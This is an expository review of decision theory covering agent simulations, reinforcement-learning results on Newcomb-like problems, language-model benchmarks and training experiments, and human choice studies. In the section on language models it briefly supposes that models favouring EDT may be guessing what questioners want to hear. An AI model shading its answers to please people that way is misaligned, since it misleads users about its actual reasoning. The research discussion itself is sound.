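Researchers have also compared the theories by writing programs that follow them and having the programs compete, or by training agents that start with no theory. In both kinds of work, the outcome depends heavily on whether the procedure rewards whole policies or single acts.

### Functional decision theory in an evolving population

Topper simulated 10,000 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected and a third followed FDT. The defectors stood in for followers of CDT, who defect regardless of what they know about the other player. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity.

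Before each game, each agent receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents assume that any other FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. They therefore cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. After 100 rounds with random partners, 1 percent of the agents reproduce and 1 percent die, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1 percent change to a random type. These are the average scores in the first generation:

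| Type | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the two simpler types, because a wrong signal sometimes led them to cooperate. Their whole advantage came from games with each other, and it was enough for them to take over the population. The advantage appeared when signals were right about 65 percent of the time. At 60 percent or less, cooperation was never worthwhile, so FDT agents behaved like defectors and spread no faster.

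FDT also won when CDT agents started with about nine tenths of the population, but only if agents could change type at random. When FDT agents are rare, they seldom meet each other, so they defect and score no better than CDT agents. They started to cooperate only after random changes had made the two groups about equal in size. Without these changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents but not the reverse, although FDT's growth to about half the population came from random changes rather than better decisions.

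The result also depends on honest signals. If a defector could send the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent does, FDT agents would cooperate with it 90 percent of the time. It would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against them, compared with 6.7 for a real FDT agent, so such defectors would spread. An agent also would not need FDT to succeed in this game, since a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who gives the FDT signal would do just as well. Topper did not include an EDT agent, but one that knew other EDT agents chose as it did would probably cooperate too.

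In the second game, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor was right 99 percent of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 in this game and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread quickly even when the population started with no FDT agents. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and accuracies, and FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs. If the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too close in size, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so it has no advantage. Causal theorists can accept all of these results, because agents in the simulation reproduce according to their average over every game, including games in which they found the box empty, and causal theorists have always agreed that one-boxers do better on that measure.

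The third game is harder to interpret. Agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and score more the closer they come to two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. But Topper's CDT agents ignore each other when they estimate the average, and nothing in CDT requires that. A causal agent can predict what other causal agents will guess without thinking that it influences them. If the CDT agents did so, both types would guess 20 and tie. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents' reasoning is rather shallow.

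### Learners that estimate the value of each act

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different acts and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. A value-based learner does this by keeping an estimate of the reward for each act in each situation. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to explore.

If Newcomb's predictor forecasts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy of 90 percent, one-boxing will earn this learner about $900,000 on average and two-boxing about $101,000, so it will learn to one-box without modeling causation. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners acted to maximize expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests adding methods from CDT for settings where that is undesirable.

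In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied a predictor who knows the agent's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. They argue that this is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while someone who reads its code knows the probabilities. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability c, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. The clear box holds 5. The expected rewards are:

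One-boxing: 10c

Two-boxing: 10c + 5

The policy as a whole: c × 10c + (1 − c) × (10c + 5) = 5 + 5c

Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10, while always two-boxing earns 5. But at any fixed value of c, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. The learner's estimates come to reflect this difference, so it two-boxes more often, c falls, and the box is full less often. Its average reward drops towards 5. The learner keeps estimates only for acts, so it can't detect that its own policy is emptying the box.

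Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no available act would earn more than the acts the policy takes, given that the agent follows it. The result assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. If another act would earn more, the learner would discover this while exploring, raise its estimate for that act and change its behavior. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem, so the learner can't settle on the best policy.

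The proof requires the learner to keep exploring. If it stops, only the acts it still takes have to be equally good, and always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one act. A learner that stopped two-boxing early enough could keep one-boxing because it would never find out what two-boxing now earns.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to stay or flee with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't follow that policy. In a version with unequal payoffs, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough did reach the right mixture. Bell and colleagues also tested a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities.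 The learners kept switching moves, in longer and longer cycles. The version of CDT that Schwarz prefers can similarly leave an agent with no stable choice.

Bell and colleagues expect similar problems for self-driving cars. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving may look worthwhile. But if they learn that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, which makes its journeys longer. The trial therefore gives a misleading estimate of how well a policy of always driving carefully would work.

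A learner could avoid this mistake by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners settled on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they considered. But there are usually far more policies than acts to evaluate, and Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this approach is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans using the worst expected result across a set of probability distributions.

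The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act. The overseer may calculate that utility with a different decision theory from the agent's. If the overseer uses EDT, one-boxing gets the higher score even before anyone opens the box. A causal agent then has a reason to one-box, because its choice affects its score.

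### Skill and attitude in language models

Large language models learn from text that includes many arguments about Newcomb's problem. A model can be good at identifying what each theory recommends without favoring the right one, and it can say that it favors a theory without acting on it. Tests of its skill, stated attitude and behavior therefore measure different things.

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that tests skill and attitude separately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, now maintains it as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with right answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. The 407 questions can have right answers because people rarely disagree about what each theory recommends. Random guessing would get 40 percent of them right.

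*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of DTBench's skill questions correctly. That is close to the maximum, so these questions can no longer distinguish between the best models.

More capable models also tend to favor EDT over CDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first finding this trend, and note that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. Better reasoning might lead models to reject CDT. Alternatively, the largest models may have absorbed more of the online writing that favors one-boxing, or they may be better at guessing what a person who asks about decision theory wants to hear.

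DTBench's attitude questions compare EDT only with CDT, though many models endorse something else. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, both named FDT every time. Since EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing and cooperating with a copy, DTBench can count a model that endorses FDT as favoring EDT. One of DTBench's developers has said the team would like to add questions about updatelessness.

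An informal test in early 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a theory from a model's choices. A writer put Newcomb's problem to seven models (versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), and all of them recommended one-boxing. When the writer cut the $1 million prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

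The writer took a switch as a sign that a model had not been reasoning from principle. But with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is now worth 0.99 × 1,001 = $991 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = $1,010. EDT, TDT and UDT therefore join CDT in recommending both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95 percent of the time. A consistent evidential agent would switch, as DeepSeek did. Grok worked out nearly the same figures but still recommended one box, which none of the four theories supports at that accuracy.

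The writer also asked about the smoking lesion. All the models that answered chose to smoke, although Kimi was not very confident. TDT and FDT recommend one-boxing and smoking, but so does EDT if the tickle defense works for the lesion and not for the predictor. The writer mostly asked each model once, in a single conversation, so the test provides little evidence about how stable the answers are.

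### How models play against similar models

Kundu and colleagues tested behavior more directly by having nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and telling each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They recorded ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

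Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a similarity score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of games at a score of 80 percent, but less often at higher scores and never at 100 percent. None of the four theories explains this pattern.

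The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. It often mentioned maximizing their own payoff and rarely mentioned the two players' combined welfare. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the copy's dilemma, a similarity score of X then gives:

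Cooperating: X × 1 + (1 − X) × (−1) = 2X − 1

Defecting: 0

Cooperating is better when X is above 50 percent. A few models instead assumed that a player who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one, which raises the threshold to 75 percent.

But a similarity score is not necessarily the probability that two models will make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues also based the scores on how similarly two models answered existing tests, including science questions, moral dilemmas and personality tests. The choice of test made almost no difference to how often the models cooperated, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, which give even an evidential agent no reason to cooperate. These models may have been reacting to the word "similarity" as much as to evidence, since some of them cooperated much less when the same information was described as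 a measure of difference.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

Bell and colleagues proved their result only for value-based learners. Developers often train language models differently, by sampling several responses to the same prompt and reinforcing the ones that score best. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether this method would teach a model to defect against its copies, and whether it would also change what the model says about decision theory.

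The researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts. Each described a single prisoner's dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the poems mention a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the problem.

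At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then raised the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the rest. Training ran for 70 steps, until Kimi's behavior stopped changing. In sample responses to the market prompt, Kimi held its price at steps 1 and 35, reasoning that an identical copy would do the same. At step 70, it cut its price because that was better whatever the other stall did.

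This result follows from the scoring. Suppose a share x of a large group cooperates, with the usual payoffs for the copy's dilemma. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector otherwise, so:

Cooperator's score: x × 1 + (1 − x) × (−1) = 2x − 1

Defector's score: x × 2 + (1 − x) × 0 = 2x

Group average: x × (2x − 1) + (1 − x) × 2x = x

| Share cooperating | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
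|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Defectors always score 1 more than cooperators, so training makes defection more common at every step. The average score falls with x, from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does. In a group of 16, the gap between defectors and cooperators is slightly larger (17/15), because no response plays against itself.

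The experiment came out this way because the training method compares each response with others drawn from the same policy, so the rest of the group stays the same whichever response it reinforces. CDT makes the same comparison when it holds the copy's move fixed. One reader of the experiment suspected that the cause was rewarding responses for scoring above the group's average, but subtracting that average only makes training less noisy. A defector would still outscore a cooperator by 1 without the subtraction.

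In some of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator scored 10 instead of 2. If a share x of the group cooperates, a defector then scores 10x and the group average is 9x − 8x², which is highest when about 56 percent cooperate. Starting from full cooperation, the average therefore rises at first as defectors spread, then falls to zero. Even an updateless agent would not always cooperate here if it could randomize independently of its copy, because mixing the two acts gives a higher expected score.

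Training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. When asked for its favorite theory 1,000 times, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing only with CDT. The number of answers that agreed only with EDT fell by about 32 percent, from roughly 69 to 47.

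Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too) and 3 were abstract. So Kimi had not simply memorized an answer to the training problem. Its score on the skill questions was just under 90 percent after training, and any decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

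The new attitude depended on how the question was asked. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a dilemma against a copy, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 responses, compared with none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, it never answered yes, before or after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

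A model can defect against a copy of itself without following CDT. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model has some probability of cooperating, which it may not know. According to the paper on the experiment, if the model knew this probability exactly, its choice would give it no evidence about the copy's, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it instead thinks every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, it should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. A model following EDT would cooperate only if it thought its probability of cooperating was likely to be close to 0 or 100 percent.

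The researchers caution that they chose a very simple design so that the effect could be observed with few resources. They doubt that companies will train models on problems this close to the copy's dilemma, and they don't know how large the effect would be in more realistic training. The most capable models still lean away from CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes this as evidence that companies are not yet doing much training of this kind, though the effect could also be weak or offset by other training.

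### Why success in training does not settle the question

Readers of the Kimi experiment disagreed about whether the training had worked. One called the method broken because the model's average reward went down. Others replied that the trained model does better than the original against any fixed opponent, and that standard reinforcement learning is meant to produce this result. Their disagreement repeats the one between one-boxers, who compare how whole groups fare, and two-boxers, who compare acts with everything else held fixed. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would have predicted its result.

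Kimi's new opinion is weak evidence for CDT for a similar reason. The researchers rewarded it for certain acts but gave it no new argument or information about the theories. Its earlier preference for theories such as FDT may likewise have come from its training text. A model's arguments can still be good, but people can assess them without counting how often the model repeats them.

Training would have pushed Kimi towards cooperation if the researchers had instead scored each response by the two players' combined payoff, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A cooperator would then have scored 1 + x on average and a defector x, so cooperation would have scored higher at every value of x. Kimi's stated views might well have shifted the same way, but the correct theory of rational choice can't depend on which scoring rule the researchers used.

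## What people choose in experiments and surveys

Students who volunteer for psychology experiments have usually read far less about Newcomb's problem than a language model's training data contains, so their choices can show how people reason before they learn what each theory recommends.

### One box, and a prisoner's dilemma with a secret

An early experiment on Newcomb's problem used few people, and some of them may have thought their choice could influence a prediction already made. To avoid this, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the predictor with a fictitious computer program that forecast each person's choice from a database. Of their 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box and 14 took both. With a sample this small, the share of one-boxers in the population they came from could be anywhere from about half to about four fifths.

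Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, also had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which they sometimes knew the opponent's move before choosing. Many defected when they knew the move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't.

This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you prefer an option when you know that an event has happened, and also when you know that it hasn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. Shafir and Tversky think people violate the principle because they don't think through each possibility. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a companion paper, adds that people may have good but different reasons for choosing the same option in each case. For example, a player might defect against a defector to avoid exploitation, and against a cooperator to get the highest payoff. A player who doesn't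 know what the other player did may find neither reason compelling.

But an evidential agent would show the same pattern if it thought the other player was likely to choose as it did. With the payoffs used earlier for the copy's dilemma, and a 90 percent chance that the two moves match, EDT gives these values:

| What the player knows about the other's move | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
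| The other player defected | −1 | 0 |
| The other player cooperated | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Once the player knows the other's move, cooperating is no longer evidence about that move, so EDT recommends defecting. A causal agent defects in all three cases. The sure-thing principle therefore raises the same dispute as dominance does about which kind of independence is required.

Generosity doesn't explain the pattern, because someone who cooperates out of concern for the other player should still do so after learning that the other player has cooperated. To find out whether people were reasoning evidentially or just failing to think the problem through, an experimenter could tell each pair how often similar pairs had made the same choice. Evidential reasoners should cooperate more as that figure rises. Kundu and colleagues varied similarity in much the same way with language models.

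### Magical thinking or a habit

Ainslie reports that Shafir and Tversky interpreted one-boxing as magical thinking. On this view, people know that their choice can only be a sign of what is in the box, but act as if it could put the million there. The choices alone can't confirm this, because an evidential theorist also takes one box while denying that the choice influences the contents. An experimenter would also have to ask people what they think their choice can affect.

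Ainslie doubts that magic is needed to explain the result, since people may just be following a habit they learned from repeated temptations. An experiment that Monterosso, Ainslie and others published in 2002 fits this account. Players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma received false reports about their partner's moves. A false report of defection disrupted cooperation more, and for longer, than a false report of cooperation disrupted defection. Ainslie sees the same asymmetry in willpower. But the experiment doesn't show that people carry this habit over to Newcomb's problem.

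Ainslie also found it hard to study such habits with groups. When lecture audiences and residents of addiction treatment programs played his game of dimes and dollars, their awareness of the social situation greatly affected their choices, as they often told him afterwards. They may have cared more about looking cooperative than about the money. The same could happen in any laboratory prisoner's dilemma with small stakes, so it is risky to infer a decision theory from how often people cooperate.

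### Cold water and healthy hearts

Newcomb's problem requires people to imagine an unusual predictor. Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) tested a more ordinary case, in which an unpleasant act seemed to be a sign of good health. This is the cold-water experiment that Holton compares with resisting temptation.

According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), researchers told 38 students that the study was about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student put a forearm into circulating cold water, exercised, and then put it in again. The researchers had invented a link between tolerance of cold water and heart health. Students who heard that a longer time indicated a healthy heart tended to keep their arm in longer after exercising, although this could not make their heart healthier.

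When the researchers asked the students whether they had tried to change their time, 29 denied it and 9 admitted it. A summary on the website Dinámicas Grupales reports that 60 percent of those who denied it believed they had the healthier type of heart, compared with 20 percent of those who admitted it. These percentages correspond to about 17 of 29 students and 2 of 9. If both groups were equally likely to hold this belief, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time. The evidence for a difference between the groups is therefore much weaker than the evidence that most students denied trying.

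CDT gives the students no reason to put up with the cold, because doing so has no effect on their hearts. A simple EDT calculation might recommend it, because a longer time suggests a healthy heart, but this holds only if healthy people still last longer than unhealthy ones. If every student adds ten seconds after hearing about the link, the extra ten seconds are not evidence about anyone's heart. A student who knows why they are holding out should therefore discount the result, as in the tickle defence.

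This may explain the denials, because students who admitted trying had a reason to doubt what their time showed, while those who didn't notice, or didn't admit it to themselves, could still enjoy the good news. If so, the students were not following EDT in its best form, since they needed to stay ignorant of their own motives. They may also have lied to the researchers to avoid embarrassment, but that explains less well why many believed the result.

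Theorists disagree about what such self-deception involves. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes two main views. On one, biased judgment simply leads people to believe what they would like to be true. On the other, one part of the self manipulates the information available to another, much as one person deceives a second. The paper supports a model in which people act partly to send themselves a signal. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) argues against modelling self-deception on lying to someone else, and cites Quattrone and Tversky's paper as an example of that approach. A student could keep an arm in the water out of wishful thinking, even if no hidden part of the student knows the truth.

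Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe the problem using causal graphs. People who deliberately change their behavior are intervening on it, so the behavior loses some of its value as evidence. They deceive themselves by treating the change as something they merely observed. Sloman and colleagues ran four dot-tracking experiments, and argue that people can deceive themselves this way only if they have enough leeway to see their act as either an intervention or an observation.

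The cold-water task leaves room for self-deception because nobody can say exactly when an arm has become too cold to bear. A person who takes only one box can hardly think they merely observed themselves doing it, so this kind of self-deception is a weak explanation of one-boxing, even if it explains the cold-water result well.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment concerned the voter's illusion, in which a voter may see their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people will vote too, and treat this as a reason to vote. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma between rough replicas. It doesn't require self-deception, because a voter can know exactly why they are voting and still think that similar people are reasoning the same way.

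### One choice for a whole series

In the experiments closest to the dieter's problem, people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They choose either one reward at a time or for a whole series at once, which psychologists call bundling. Bundling can make people more patient without changing how much they want either reward.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, illustrate this with a person who discounts by Ainslie's hyperbolic curve, with a k of 0.003 per day. The person can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year. In the bundled version, a single choice produces three payments of the chosen amount, one year apart:

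| | Value of the $500 option | Value of the $1,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | $500 | $477 |
| Three payments | $895 | $1,024 |

The person prefers the smaller sum if there is one payment and the larger sums if there are three. The immediate $500 has a large advantage, but the second and third pairs are far enough away that the person values the larger sum more in each. Bundling would change nothing if there were only a steady discount for each year of delay. If $1,000 in a year is worth 95 percent as much as $500 now, the larger sum is also worth 95 percent as much as the smaller one in each later pair and in total. A flat cut to everything that isn't immediate, as in the snack example, can also produce the reversal if the steady discount is small.

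Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with undergraduates in 2001. As Ainslie describes the experiment, they first used an auction procedure to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. They then offered the student a series of five such choices, to be made either one at a time (the "free" condition) or with a single choice at the start for the whole series (the "forced" condition). Many more students chose the larger sums in the forced condition. Kirby and Guastello reported an even greater effect when they repeated the experiment with slices of pizza.

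In that design, bundling also increases the total amount at stake, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden removed this difference by keeping the totals at $500 and $1,000 and dividing them into one, three or nine payments. They gave 252 adults hypothetical choices online and adjusted the delay until each person found the two options about equally good. People accepted longer delays when the money came in a series, and the effect was largest for nine payments. Adding up hyperbolic values predicted the results fairly well. The average error was small and not significantly different from zero, though they could not show that it was negligible.

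Rats respond to bundling too. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats two levers. One delivered between 25 and 150 microliters of sugar water immediately, and the other always delivered 150 microliters after three seconds. In the standalone condition, each press produced one reward. In the bundled condition, each press produced the chosen reward three times, six seconds apart, before the rat could choose again.

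Each rat had 72 sessions on separate days. The first 18 were standalone, the next 36 bundled and the last 18 standalone again. When the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microliters, the rats chose the delayed reward noticeably more often in the bundled condition. The difference was statistically significant in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 in the first, p = 0.03 in the second). At the other amounts, the rats mostly made the same choice in both conditions.

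The rat results show that the effect of bundling doesn't depend on instructions, culture or a wish to please the experimenter. After the bundled sessions, the rats also seemed somewhat more patient with single choices than before (p = 0.06). This could be a lasting habit, but every rat had also had many more days of practice with the levers by then, so we can't tell whether bundling caused the change.

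All four decision theories allow for the effect of bundling. A press that delivers three rewards causes all three, so a causal agent counts them all. But the choice the dieter makes at the shop door tonight doesn't determine what happens on the next 100 evenings. A dieter who could pay once for a month of meals would be like the forced group, while one who has to decide again each evening is like the free group and needs some other reason to take later evenings into account.

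### Telling people that one choice predicts the rest

The results from Kirby and Guastello's third group bear more directly on the dispute between CDT and EDT. These students chose freely each time, but were told at the start that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". They chose the larger sums more often than the free group and less often than the forced group.

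Suppose that, when making the first choice, a student values the smaller sum at $2 more than the larger one. For each of the four later choices, the student values the larger sum at $1 more. Let the rise be how much more likely the student is to take the larger sum on each later occasion after taking it now rather than refusing it. Then:

Larger minus smaller = 4 × 1 × rise − 2

In the forced condition, the rise is 100 points and taking the larger sums is better by $2. When the student chooses freely, the larger sum is better only if the rise exceeds 50 points. The dieter needed a rise of only 1 point because there were 100 evenings to come. The students had only four later choices, so the suggestion should change the minds of only those who were already close to indifferent or took it as very strong evidence. Kirby and Guastello used an auction to find sums that each student only just preferred,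 which made such changes easier to detect.

For an evidential student, hearing that this choice predicts the others increases the rise, so EDT can explain why the suggested group fell between the other two. CDT can explain it only if the suggestion also made students think their first choice would have a larger effect, which is quite possible. A student who hears that the first choice sets a pattern may try to be consistent, or may expect a bad first choice to weaken their resolve later, as in Ainslie's theory of willpower. The suggestion could also have reminded students of the later choices or led them to guess which answer the researchers wanted. Ainslie himself calls the result suggestive, but hardly proof that willpower depends on self-prediction.

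Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011). They paid the students for four choices made two weeks apart. Smokers chose the larger, later sums more often when the researchers suggested that they see the choices as a series or made the first choice binding. Neither change had this effect on non-smokers. One explanation is that non-smokers already tended to think of such choices as a series. But each condition had only about ten smokers and ten non-smokers if the groups were equal in size, so the difference needs to be tested in a larger sample.

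*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, counts four experiments on bundling, three of them with positive results. It says that both Kirby and Guastello's study and Hofmeyr and colleagues' study found an improvement after the suggestion and a larger one after the forced choice. But Hofmeyr and colleagues reported that only the smokers improved. Stein and Madden's study has since added to the evidence for bundling, but it didn't test the suggestion. There is therefore much less evidence for the effect of the suggestion, which is the one that bears on CDT and EDT, than for the effect of bundling.

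Thinking about a series of choices might also weaken self-control. Someone choosing between a healthy breakfast and a tasty one may take the tasty one today because they can eat well on plenty of other mornings. The dieter who eats tonight and plans to abstain from tomorrow reasons the same way. Suggesting that today's choice predicts the later ones could discourage this reasoning, but reminding people that they will choose again could encourage it.

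A better test of the two theories would make a person's choice evidence about something it can't affect. For example, researchers could have a group of students choose and seal their answers, then show that new students usually make the same choice as a match with a similar background in the first group. Each new student's payment would depend partly on the match's sealed answer. A student following causal decision theory would ignore that answer, while one following evidential decision theory might choose the larger sum because doing so indicates that the match did too. This would restore the structure of Newcomb's problem, with modest sums and another student as the predictor.

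Figures from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Ainslie cites research in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters kept their weight down. He argues that smokers and drinkers do better because they can give up completely, while dieters have to eat something and can always find an exception. He also mentions Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but report that abstaining on the Sabbath takes little effort. Both observations fit the idea that rules without exceptions are easier to follow. But food and nicotine affect the body differently, and Sabbath observance has religious and social support that a diet lacks.

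### What philosophers and others say they would do

People surveyed about Newcomb's problem give an opinion rather than choose between real boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent favored taking both boxes and 31.2 percent taking one, according to *Newcomb's problem*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Among those who chose a side, about 56 percent were two-boxers. Decision theorists have traditionally favored two-boxing too, as Yudkowsky noted of those writing around the time of Eells.

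Philosophy students are more evenly split. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on LessWrong, gives the answers of 217 undergraduates to an earlier PhilPapers survey. Of these, 40 accepted or leaned towards one box and 35 accepted or leaned towards two. More than half (114) said they were not familiar enough with the problem to answer. The post also reports that atheists tend to favor two boxes, while theists and LessWrong readers tend to favor one.

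These differences could have several causes. LessWrong readers have seen many arguments for TDT and its successors, and people who like such arguments are more likely to stay on the forum. Philosophers may favor two boxes because they understand the causal argument better than undergraduates do, or because they learn it from teachers who accept it. The question is only "one box or two boxes?", so respondents have to recall the predictor's accuracy and the size of the prizes.

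The LessWrong post favors taking one box but treats disagreement with most philosophers as a reason to look at the question again. That is sensible if philosophers reached their view by examining arguments, since they may have noticed something that others missed. But even then, a majority of 56 percent is weak evidence, and it adds nothing for someone who has already examined the same arguments and can see why each side accepts them.

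People with higher general intelligence tend to cooperate less in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, while more capable language models tend to favor EDT, which recommends cooperating with a copy. These findings need not conflict, because most human players face strangers rather than copies. An intelligent player may defect because they follow CDT or because they realistically estimate that the two players are not very alike.

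People also make choices that nearly every theorist would call mistakes. Stanovich and West (1999) cite research showing that people violate the axioms of utility theory, don't always obey the rules of probability and often fail to apply basic logic. Nobody takes these errors as a reason to revise the rules of probability, and people who make them can often see the mistake once someone explains it. Newcomb's problem is different, because people on both sides can follow the calculations and still disagree. Shafir and Tversky could call cooperation in their experiment a failure of reasoning only by assuming that the sure-thing principle applies there. An evidential theorist who expects the two players to choose alike would say the principle doesn't apply.
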